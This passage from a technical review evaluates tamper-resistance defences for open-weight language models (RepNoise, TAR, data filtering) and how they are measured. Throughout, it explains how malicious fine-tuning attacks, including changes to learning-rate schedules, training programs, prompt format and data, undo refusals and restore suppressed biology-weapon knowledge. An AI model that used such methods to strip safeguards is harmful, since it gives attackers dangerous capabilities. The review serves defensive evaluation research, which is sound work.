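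They did the same with three of the TAR team's attacks. Before any attack, the safeguarded model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the chance level. In the original tests, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. In the best of five runs, each attack raised it above 60%, not far below the 70.5% of the model without TAR. The attacks succeeded when repeated a few times, even though nobody had designed them to exploit a weakness in TAR.

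The training software also affected the results. Qi and colleagues replaced each team's own attack program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. They kept the same data and settings, although the programs differed in small details, such as which words counted towards the loss. With the new program, the attacks on RepNoise succeeded more consistently and left the model as vulnerable as one with no defence. The attacks on TAR also became more stable and generally more successful. An evaluator who finds that a safeguard holds should therefore check that the attack program works well on an ordinary model, and preferably try a second program.

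Qi and colleagues next changed the schedule, which determines how the learning rate varies during training. One of the TAR team's attacks had given very different results from run to run and sometimes failed. With a schedule the TAR team had not tried, and no other change, it succeeded consistently. The TAR team had tried LoRA and reported that it largely broke the safeguard, but they did not emphasize this in their security claims, and an average over 28 attacks gave the result little weight.

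The last variation involved no training. The standard WMDP test presents a question as plain text and compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next output. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format the model was built for. The model then tended to answer in sentences, so GPT-4o or human readers worked out which option it had chosen. The first TAR release scored about 25% on the standard test and more than 45% in the chat format. Much of the supposedly suppressed knowledge was still available, and the usual scoring method had missed it. The second release did not have this weakness.

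### What the original tests had missed

The second release also frequently replied with nonsense when Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless biology questions they had written, such as "What is microbiology?" They used GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how improbable the answers were. This measure, called perplexity, was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first release and 16.4 for the second.

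The damage went well beyond biology. The TAR team had judged general knowledge mainly by MMLU, which is multiple-choice. On tests that require it to write out an answer, the losses were far greater:

| Test (scores in %) | Original model | First TAR release | Second TAR release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH, reasoning | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
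| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Sorry-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

In the last two rows, both releases complied with more harmful requests than the original model did. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training may have overwritten some of the earlier refusal training. A developer who adopted TAR to reduce one risk would have increased another, and the tests in the original paper would not have revealed it.

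These side effects also make the safeguard harder to judge. A model that has nearly lost the ability to solve school mathematics problems may score low on WMDP-Bio because the training damaged it broadly. MMLU alone would not have shown the extent of the damage, so a tester also needs tests of general ability that require open-ended written answers.

### Why some attacks on TAR had failed

Qi and colleagues also asked why TAR held against some attacks. They plotted the attacker's loss during two of the original attacks and found that it rose sharply within the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspected that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke before the attacker's training could achieve anything.

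A single parameter is enough to show the effect. Let $u$ be its distance from the value the attacker wants, and let the attacker's loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}ku^2$, where $k$ measures how steep the loss is. The gradient is $ku$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$u_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta k)\,u.$$

If $\eta k = 3$, the distance doubles with every step, and after ten steps the parameter is 1,024 times as far away as at the start. If $\eta k = 0.3$, the distance shrinks by 30% with every step, and after ten steps less than 3% of the original distance is left. The loss has the same shape in both cases and the step size is what differs, so steepness stops only an attacker whose steps are too long.

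If TAR worked in a similar way, steadier early training should defeat it. Qi and colleagues tested this prediction with the new schedule. The spike in the loss largely disappeared, the loss then fell smoothly towards zero, and the attack largely restored the model's WMDP-Bio score every time. They concluded that TAR's effectiveness may depend on instability in the first few steps. Unlike the repeated runs, this attack was adaptive. Much as Tramèr and colleagues recommend, Qi and colleagues examined the defence, formed a hypothesis about why attacks failed, and made one simple change to test it.

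Tamirisa and colleagues had interpreted similar behaviour more favourably. In their 1,000-step attack, the model stayed close to maximum entropy for about the first 200 steps, which they took as clear evidence that the training was working as intended. Qi and colleagues agree that training for high entropy could produce the instability. But an attacker can avoid an unstable start, whereas they would have to teach the model any missing knowledge again.

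TAR's apparent strength therefore resembles that of the image defences with obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues identified exploding gradients as one cause of obfuscation, and in both fields a standard attack failed although the model was still vulnerable. But in the image defences, a long chain of computations made the gradient unusable, and the attacker had to reformulate the search. TAR's gradient seems to have pointed in a useful direction and to have disrupted the attack mainly because of its size, so a much smaller change to the attack was enough.

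One of the old warning signs had also been present in the tests of TAR, where LoRA did better than full fine-tuning with otherwise identical settings. Full fine-tuning can make any change to a model that LoRA can, so it is in principle the more powerful attack, and its worse result suggested a fault in how it was running. The thermometer designers' weaker attack had similarly outdone their stronger one. Testers of other safeguards can look for the same sign. They can also be suspicious of a model that learns nothing from a long attack, since even the randomly initialized model in the RepNoise team's control experiment learned to imitate the harmful examples.

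### A test for real unlearning

The designers of both safeguards described them as removing information from the model. Qi and colleagues proposed a simple check, which is to fine-tune the model on data that doesn't contain that information. If the model regains the information anyway, it must have been in the weights the whole time, and the safeguard had only made it harder for the model to express.

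RepNoise failed this check. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. They tried two harmless sets on three benchmarks, with five runs each. TAR failed too. When they trained the TAR model on TAR's own retain set, it regained much of its WMDP-Bio score, both with the TAR team's training program and with Qi and colleagues' own.

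Tamirisa and colleagues had run a similar experiment with a better outcome. They fine-tuned the biology version of TAR on economics texts to see whether ordinary users could still adapt the model. Its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. In the chemistry version, the score for suppressed knowledge fell slightly. These results are encouraging for someone who wants to build an economics assistant without accidentally weakening the safeguard, but they cover only one unrelated dataset. A claim that the knowledge is gone implies that no unrelated data will restore it, so the failure with the retain set is enough to refute that claim.

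The check also shows why evaluating RepNoise and TAR required a different kind of evidence from what their designers had collected. Both teams had measured the model's outputs before and after attacks with harmful data. Until some attack succeeds, such a test can't distinguish a model that no longer contains an answer from one that still contains it but can't currently produce it.

### The TAR team's response

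Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of the criticism. They cleaned the retain set, which led to the second release, and corrected the software bug. They then reran their attacks, three times each with different seeds. The average WMDP-Bio score after an attack rose from 31.3% in the first version of the paper to 35.2%.

Tamirisa and colleagues reduced their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds. They also softened the summary in the version they published at ICLR in 2025. They had earlier called tamper resistance a "tractable problem", but now wrote only that progress on it was possible.

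The narrower claim fits the re-test better, because Qi and colleagues attacked TAR for 1,000 steps, which doesn't strictly refute a claim about 500. But the attacks in the revised paper lasted 500 steps by default, and Tamirisa and colleagues still found that resistance varied when the attacker used methods such as LoRA or some learning rates unlike those in the rehearsals. TAR was therefore not a worst-case defence even at 500 steps. In their note on the corrections, Tamirisa and colleagues address the contaminated data and the shuffling, but leave open whether TAR depends on an unstable start.

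The two groups disagree less than their results might suggest. Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance increases the resources an attacker needs at the start but "can eventually be circumvented", and that it should supplement other measures. Qi and colleagues accept that RepNoise and TAR may still do this in some cases and that later versions may do better. They add that a defence can make attacks require more resources on average without improving security in the worst case.

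The value of such an increase depends on its size and how long it lasts. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, the attacker needs five runs on average, so the computing bill is five times as high. Finding out why a defence works also takes skill and time, but only the first attacker has to do it.

Athalye and colleagues argued that a classifier is no more robust if a defence makes the search for an adversarial example take ten seconds instead of one. That is reasonable when both times are trivial. A durable safeguard, however, is supposed to make attacks harder. A tenfold increase in time would deter some people if the original attack took a month, but hardly anyone if it took ten minutes.

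## How resistance changes with the attacker's budget

If a developer fine-tunes a safeguarded model for 500 steps and it stays safe, the result is evidence only about attacks of that kind and length. Once the weights are released, an attacker can choose to train for longer. In the two-parameter example, a safeguard that looked intact after 20 steps was gone after 60. Published evaluations show a similar gap. Designers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best withstand only several hundred when outsiders test them, as Hossain and colleagues note, citing the review by Casper and colleagues.

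Researchers working on image classifiers faced the same problem. The 2019 guide by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advises testers to plot an attack's success against the number of iterations and to check that doubling the number doesn't make the attack more successful. The guide's reason, which Zloczower and colleagues repeat, is that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

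A cost curve applies this check to fine-tuning. The tester saves copies of the model at intervals during an attack, then plots the harmfulness and general capability of each copy against the amount of training so far. If $H(b)$ and $C(b)$ are the harmfulness and capability after the attacker has spent a budget $b$, the cheapest success on the curve is

$$b^* = \min \{\, b : H(b) > \varphi \ \text{ and } \ C(b) \ge c \,\},$$

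where $\varphi$ is the threshold for harm and $c$ the least capability the attacker can accept. The tester also needs the curve of an undefended model under the same attack, because the safeguard's contribution is the difference between the two values of $b^*$. If no point on the curve meets both conditions, the tester knows only that this attack needs more training than the longest run.

### Six defences over three epochs

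Zloczower and colleagues drew cost curves for six of the fifteen methods in their survey: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each method to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr families. They then fine-tuned the 24 defended models on 9,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails for three epochs (passes through the data). They repeated the attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models, and trained the undefended originals in the same way.

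At 21 checkpoints in each run, the team measured harmfulness with a StrongREJECT grader on 1,000 prompts that were not in the attack data. They measured capability as the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests totalling 600 questions. The attack was the same for every defence and did not target any particular weakness, so the points along each curve differ only in the amount of attack training.

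In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. After three epochs on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model scored 0.528, so it made almost no difference which defence the developer had used, or whether the developer had used one.

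Other runs at the highest learning rate turned out differently:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at the end | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at the end | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, 0.241 at the end | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

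Attacking the Vaccine model made it both more harmful and more capable than the version the attacker had downloaded. CTRAP is designed so that harmful training ruins the model, and such training did reduce its capability by about 13%. An attacker might accept that loss, although it slightly exceeds the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues use.

Testing intermediate checkpoints is useful because an attacker can save copies during fine-tuning and keep the most useful one. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked and then fell as the model lost its general capability. A tester who measured only the final model would record a harmfulness score of 0.241 and miss the peak.

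VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the pattern. Harmfulness stayed low at every checkpoint and learning rate. However, the defended model's capability at release was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the original Zephyr, so the defense removed over a third of the model's measured capability before any attack. VAA didn't keep harmfulness low on Qwen3, and nobody has explained the difference.

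Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay malicious fine-tuning. Their curves suggest the delay is often short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

The experiment has several limits. Each run used a single random seed, and shuffling the data had changed the outcome for both RepNoise and TAR, so an increase as small as 0.022 in one run could be chance. The 72 runs come from only 24 defended models, so they are not independent tests. All the runs used one dataset and one training objective. The attacker trained for longer on the same 9,000 examples, so the curves don't show the effect of more varied data. The team had also used the capability questions to choose settings for four of the defences, which may make those defences look stronger than they are. Unlike RepNoise, none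 of the six methods works mainly by removing harmful information. Training also stopped after three epochs, so VAA on Zephyr might still fail in a later one.

These limits cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. A stronger attack or a random seed more favourable to the attacker could only have made the worst case worse, and the attack used here already undid most of the defences.

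### Spending the budget on a search

An attacker can also divide a budget among many short runs and keep the most successful one. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues measured what this achieves by testing 21 models against nine attacks. For eight of the attacks, they ran 40 trials on each model, with a search program using the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones. The ninth attack optimizes an artificial prompt inside the model without changing the weights. Each run of it took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning attack, so they used a configuration that had worked for other researchers instead of searching for one.

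With lost capability limited to 10%, the worst-case score exceeded 0.68 for every model in an earlier version of the paper, including the five with special defences. In the current version, which gives the attacker more harmful examples, it exceeded 0.74. Some of the smallest models scored a little lower, but not because their safeguards were better. After malicious tampering, the 0.6-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion version 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the small model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

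More data also helped the attacker. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, and the best harmfulness scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70 with a similar loss of capability. Measuring the attacker's budget only in training steps would leave out this effect. Both measures matter because an attacker may find it easier to train for longer than to collect good examples, or the reverse.

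TAR was the most successful defence on this measure, but it was only partly successful. It lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.21 compared with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the earlier version of the tests, but by only 0.12 against the attacker with more examples. Its effect on the average attack was larger. Scored with a second version of the StrongREJECT grader, harmfulness after malicious attacks averaged 0.41 with TAR and 0.76 without it. TAR would therefore hinder an attacker who picked one method at random much more than one who could run the whole search.

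TAR severely reduced the model's capability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model and about 10% for guessing. In 22% of its responses, it failed to give a letter. When Hossain and colleagues had another model grade the answers more leniently, the score rose only to 24%, so most of the loss came from reduced capability rather than answer format. Because the 10% limit is relative to each model's own starting score, an attacker of the TAR model had to preserve a score of only about 16%, which no attacker would accept from an ordinary model of that size. Some of TAR's apparent vulnerability and some of its apparent safety therefore reflect the damage the defence had already done to the model.

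Designers can reasonably object that such tests tune the attack but not the defence. Hossain and colleagues responded by running a 30-trial search over the training settings of Booster and a variant of TAR, selecting for low harmfulness after a deliberately weakened attack. The tuned defences did better against that attack, which suggests that careful tuning can protect a model from an attacker with limited resources, and that evaluations with default settings may underrate a defence. But the search tuned each defence against an attack that was already fixed. Developers who release open weights must choose the defence first, and anyone who downloads the model can then use the full-strength attack.

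### The tamper resistance integral

A table of full cost curves is hard to rank, so researchers have tried to compress each curve into one number. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, define a model's safety $S(t)$ after $t$ training steps as its error rate on WMDP-Bio, and its capability $C(t)$ as its average accuracy on MMLU and two other tests. They multiply the two and average the product over an attack of $T$ steps:

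$$\mathrm{TRI} = \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T S(t)\, C(t)\, dt.$$

They call this the tamper resistance integral. Their formula omits the factor $1/T$, but the values they report are all between 0 and 1, which fits the averaged version.

The integral improves on a test that measures the model only at the start and end. Dahlgren and Muhamed point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps before failing is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state. Multiplying safety and capability at each moment also prevents a model from scoring high by being safe at one time and capable at another.

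However, very different curves can have the same integral. Suppose that two invented models keep a constant capability of 0.60 through a 500-step attack, and that their safety develops as follows:

| Steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of model A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Safety of model B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

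Joining the points with straight lines, and so counting the first and last values at half weight, gives for model A

$$\mathrm{TRI} = 0.60 \times \frac{0.35 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.15}{5} = 0.348,$$

and for model B

$$\mathrm{TRI} = 0.60 \times \frac{0.35 + 0.64 + 0.58 + 0.58 + 0.50 + 0.25}{5} = 0.348.$$

Safety here means the error rate, so after 500 steps model A answers 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly and model B answers 50%. If a score of 60% would give an attacker real help, model A fails between steps 300 and 400, while model B stays below that threshold throughout the attack. If 40% is enough to help, model B fails before step 200 and model A lasts longer. To choose between them, the developer needs to know the threshold and the attacker's likely budget, neither of which is included in the integral.

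The product also gives the same score to a model with safety of 0.9 and capability of 0.4 as to one with safety of 0.4 and capability of 0.9, although the second is far more useful to an attacker. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would have safety of 0.75 and capability of 0.25, giving an integral of about 0.19.

Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked eleven models in four ways, for 500 steps each, and tested them every 100 steps. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini scored highest, at 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. Llama 3 8B with TAR scored lowest, at 0.145, which is below the score for guessing. Its average safety was 0.917, which means that it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would get about 25% by guessing, so this one probably often failed to produce a valid answer, as Hossain and colleagues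 had also observed.

Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during safety training, scored 0.321, the best result for a purpose-built defence. The undefended model scored 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed treat the 0.005 gap as an advantage, but the undefended model's score changed by more, 0.022, when they halved the number of examples per step. The undefended model was also the slightly newer Llama 3.1, so the defence was not the only difference between the two models.

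An integral can still serve as a quick summary, as long as the full curve appears with it. The curve is needed because the integral averages over the attack, while an attacker needs only one checkpoint where the model is both harmful and capable.

### Why training steps are a poor unit

Training steps are the usual unit for measuring an attacker's budget, but the attacker controls how much each step achieves. Rosati and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models with unlearning safeguards at five learning rates and counted the steps until the suppressed biological knowledge came back. At the lowest rate, the TAR model had reached only 30.7% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps, barely above its starting score of 29.0%. At the four higher rates, it passed 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps. A developer could therefore describe the same safeguard as lasting more than 500 steps or fewer than 70,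 depending on the learning rate used in the attack.

The number and length of examples per step also vary, and the training method makes a further difference. *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence against harmful reinforcement learning, reports that published attacks with full fine-tuning typically take up to 250 steps, while some with LoRA take 2,000 to 2,500. It estimates that the LoRA attacks nevertheless need about as much computing time as its own attacks, which took 1.00 to 1.83 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). A tenfold difference in steps may therefore make little difference to computing time.

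A better basis is the number of arithmetic operations, which doesn't depend on the chip. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use this unit for prompt-based attacks. They plot the share of harmful requests that succeed against the computation spent, and find how much is needed to reach 50%. Attacks on two models can both eventually reach a 100% success rate even if one model takes ten times as much computation.

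Their results also show that the computation needed for one attack can be a misleading measure of security. An attack that uses gradients needed 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. An attack with ready-made prompt templates needed only 2.8 times as much, and on the larger model it used less than a tenth of the computation of the gradient attack. Reporting only the gradient attack would therefore greatly overstate the security gained from the larger model. These figures don't carry over to fine-tuning, but there too a safeguard's resistance depends on the attack that needs the least computation.

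### From steps to tokens, hours and dollars

A developer can report the size of an attack as the number of tokens (words and word fragments) processed, the computing time, the money spent and the number of tries. These measures mean more to a reader than the number of training steps.

The attack by Zloczower and colleagues makes a convenient example. One run had 3,375 steps of eight examples, and each example had at most 512 tokens, so the model processed at most

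$$3{,}375 \times 8 \times 512 \approx 13.8 \text{ million tokens}.$$

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to compute the gradients. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (1.38 \times 10^7) \approx 6.6 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations}.$$

If a data-centre GPU sustains $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 74 minutes and costs about $2.50. The true figures are probably lower because many examples are shorter than the limit and LoRA skips some of the gradient calculations, although memory-saving techniques can add computation. Zloczower and colleagues did not publish the total computing time, but this estimate is close to the range in *Token Buncher*.

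The same method shows how much a count of steps can conceal. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on filtered data, the longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens on a model with 6.86 billion parameters. The two attacks compare as follows:

| | Zloczower and colleagues | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3,375 | 10,000 |
| Tokens | At most 13.8 million | About 300 million |
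| Operations | $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Time on one GPU | 74 minutes | 23 hours |
| Rent at $2 an hour | $2.50 | $46 |

The second attack had three times as many steps but took almost 19 times as much computation. It needed about 0.04% of the computation used to train the model originally, and most people with a serious purpose could afford it.

These are prices for a single run. An attacker who repeated the first attack 40 times to find good settings would pay about $100 and occupy one GPU for two days, or 40 GPUs for little more than an hour. A report should therefore give the cost of the whole search as well as the cost of the successful run. It should also give the cost of repeating a known attack separately, as ENISA's scheme does. These sums exclude skilled labour, which may well be the first attacker's largest expense.

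### The missing exponential

Measuring attacks in operations makes it possible to compare a safeguard with a cipher. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the work for an attacker who tries every key, but adds almost no work for the user. A safeguard that made fine-tuning 1,000 times as expensive, raising the price of the $2.50 run to $2,500, would add about 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

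No known weight-level safeguard has a setting that works like key length, where a small increase multiplies the attacker's work. In the two-parameter example the relationship is reversed, because making the starting values ten times smaller added only a fixed 24 steps to the attack. TAR lasted longer when its designers simulated longer attacks during training, but they had to run every additional simulated step in every round.

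SpecDef comes closest to what a developer needs, because it is quick to apply and lets the developer choose how much to slow training. Rosati and colleagues (2026) applied it to ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model in under 15 seconds. But an informed attacker can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and choosing a stronger slowdown doesn't increase the computation this requires.

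Refusal safeguards also have a maximum useful number of bits. Developers often publish the pretrained model, which has not yet learned to refuse, alongside the chat version. According to *Token Buncher*, turning a pretrained model into a comparably harmful assistant takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, about 270 to 1,400 times as much as removing the refusals from a chat model, or roughly 8 to 10 bits more. If a safeguard increased the compute needed to fine-tune the chat version by more than that, an attacker would do better to start from the pretrained model, which still contains whatever dangerous knowledge was in its training data.

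## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by filtering its training data, which means removing documents on that subject before training begins. Casper and colleagues note that language models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences currently available, because no later user can reactivate a capability that the model never had.

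### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Refusal training and most unlearning leave facts in the weights, so undoing a single change can bring back thousands of them, including facts that aren't in the attacker's data. Qi and colleagues saw this when training on harmless text restored much of the TAR model's biology score. If the weights don't contain the facts, the attacker's data has to supply them.

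Suppose that reversing a suppression takes $R$ training examples, however many facts it hides, and that teaching one new fact takes $c$ examples. An attacker who needs $N$ facts then pays

$$R \ \text{ if they are suppressed,} \qquad cN \ \text{ if they are absent.}$$

With $R = 200$, $c = 10$ and $N = 2{,}000$, the attacker needs 200 examples in the first case and 20,000 in the second. Real knowledge doesn't divide so neatly, since a model can infer some facts from others, but this difference suggests a way to test whether facts are suppressed or absent. An evaluator can fine-tune a model on half of the facts and question it about the other half, which the model should mostly fail to answer unless those facts were only suppressed.

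The protection in this sketch is also limited, because $cN$ is finite and an attacker who spends that much gets roughly the model that the developer chose not to train.

### The *Deep Ignorance* models

For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. The models differed in how strictly the team had filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

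The first filter was a list of 6,178 keywords, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on such biology. Documents containing at least two of the keywords went to the second filter, a small classifier that evaluated the text itself. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so the whole process added less than 1% to the computation for training.

The "strong" version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The "weak" version used the classifier only in the second phase and removed 5.0% of the documents in that phase.

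The keyword list was deliberately crude. In a test on varied documents, it flagged 98% of those on the target subject, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. Even so, filtering barely reduced general ability. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%.

### Correcting the benchmark

WMDP-Bio was a poor measure of these models' knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. When the team showed three other language models only the four answer options, without the question, all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Removing those left 868 questions. The team also built a 1,076-question version in which the model is never shown the options together. Instead, the model gives a probability to each answer separately, and the tester compares them.

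| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| The 405 with shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| The 868 corrected ones | 43.2% | 34.7% |
| The 1,076 with options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |

On the original benchmark, the filtered model seems to have kept a fair amount of the target knowledge, but when the options are scored separately, it does no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't explain its lower scores. When the team gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, both gained about two percentage points on the corrected questions.

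The table also shows that the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is similar in size but had much more training, scored 64.6% on the corrected questions, over 20 points higher than the unfiltered model.

### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 biology papers, including papers the benchmark's writers had drawn their questions from. Two passes through the papers came to about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took 17 hours on two GPUs. The team ran the attack four times on each model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA.

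For comparison, *Deep Ignorance* tested the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text. One version added latent adversarial training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these safeguards did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites that ratio as evidence for filtering. But the ratio compares filtering with safeguards that fail quickly, and *Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms.

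Fine-tuning on harmless data is a better test of whether the knowledge was absent. When the team fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia articles in the same way, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. RepNoise and TAR had failed this kind of test. However, the team tried only one harmless dataset, and ordinary biology papers would be a harder test than Wikipedia.

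One kind of attack, which optimized disturbances to the filtered models' internal activations, was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores, but it didn't raise their scores when the options were judged separately. The team suspects that the disturbances taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

### Supplying the information in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when the user provides it. The team wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstracts, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the widest range of attacks. But every combination of defences failed when the team fine-tuned the models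 and also supplied the abstracts.

The team points out that if an attacker can find the information with a search tool, the model adds little, because the attacker could read it directly. That reply is fair for a single fact in a single abstract, but weaker for an attacker who needs help understanding a technical literature, because a capable model would be useful for that.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. The team tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from other researchers, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance, and examples in the prompt got it to misbehave more easily than the unfiltered one. The team argues that complying with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any data. A developer who filters out dangerous biology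 still needs another way to protect the model's refusals.

Adding falsehoods didn't help either. The team trained some filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong. These models' scores on the target questions often went up, possibly because the false papers made them more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

### A break after 126 steps

Rosati and colleagues (2026) included the strongly filtered model in their comparison of safeguards. At the highest learning rate they tested, its WMDP-Bio score passed 60% after an average of about 126 steps, far fewer than the earlier figure of 10,000. At the next lower rate, it had reached only 47.6% when the run ended at 510 steps. Filtering was still the most resistant of the existing methods by their measure, since nine models with other safeguards needed only 20 to 66 steps at the highest rate.

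The two papers tested the same model in different ways:

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack data | 24,453 research papers | 1,020 of the benchmark's own questions |
| Test questions | The 868 corrected ones and the 1,076 with options scored separately | 255 others from the full, uncorrected benchmark |
| Score before the attack | 34.7% on the corrected questions, 39.9% on all | 40.8% |
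| Threshold for success | None | 60% |
| Longest run | 10,000 steps | 510 steps |

Starting accuracy does not explain the difference between the two papers' results, because their figures on the uncorrected benchmark are less than one percentage point apart, which is two or three questions out of 255.

The 60% threshold doesn't explain the fast break either, since a lower threshold would have made it faster still. The unfiltered model, which had read everything the filter removed, scored only 52.8% on the full benchmark. Restoring the contents of the missing documents would therefore not by itself have taken the filtered model past 60%, so it must have learned something else as well.

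The attack data is the likeliest source. Three passes through the 1,020 questions took 510 steps, so 126 steps covered about 750 questions, each seen once. That is very little biology, but it may be enough to learn how the benchmark's authors tend to write a correct answer. A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose that the 255 test questions contained the usual share of shortcut questions, 31.8%, and that the attacked model got all of these right while doing no better than before on the rest. Its score would be

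$$0.318 + 0.682 \times 0.347 \approx 0.555.$$

Shortcuts could therefore account for most, but not all, of the rise from 40.8% to the final average of 61.8%. To reach 61.8%, the model would also have to score about 44% on the remaining questions, roughly what the unfiltered model scored on them. The rest of the rise could come from biology that the filter missed and the attack brought out, or from subtler patterns in the questions. Some of it may be luck. With 255 questions, the standard error of a single run is about three points, and Rosati and colleagues stopped each run once its score passed 60%, which made runs more likely to end on a score raised by chance.

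Differences in the training set-up also make the results harder to interpret. *Deep Ignorance* used a single learning rate, between the two at which Rosati and colleagues tested the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues also returned to the lower rate, where the model had resisted, and used many more examples in each step. The model then passed 60% in around 200 steps. They suggest that filtering may obscure the gradient, as some of the old image defences did. If so, part of its apparent strength would disappear under a better attack. But this attack processed about 40 times as many examples as the 126-step one, all from the same 1,020 questions, so it also gave the model far more practice on the benchmark.

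The two studies rule out starting accuracy and the threshold as explanations for their different results, but the attack data, the test questions and the training set-up all changed together, so the cause is still unclear. To find it, someone would have to fine-tune the filtered model on the questions and test it on the corrected set, and separately fine-tune it on the papers and test it on the full benchmark. The unfiltered model should go through the same attacks, because Rosati and colleagues give no step count for it. If it also needed about 100 steps to pass 60%, filtering would have added almost nothing against this attack.

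Until then, a developer can't claim that filtering keeps a model below 60% on WMDP-Bio for 10,000 steps, because one attack has disproved it. The narrower claim that teaching the model the missing biology takes a lot of text may still be true.

### The price of teaching the subject again

The amount of text the filter removed gives a rough ceiling on that price. If the documents removed by the strong filter were of average length, they contained

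$$0.084 \times 500 + 0.094 \times 50 \approx 47 \text{ billion tokens},$$

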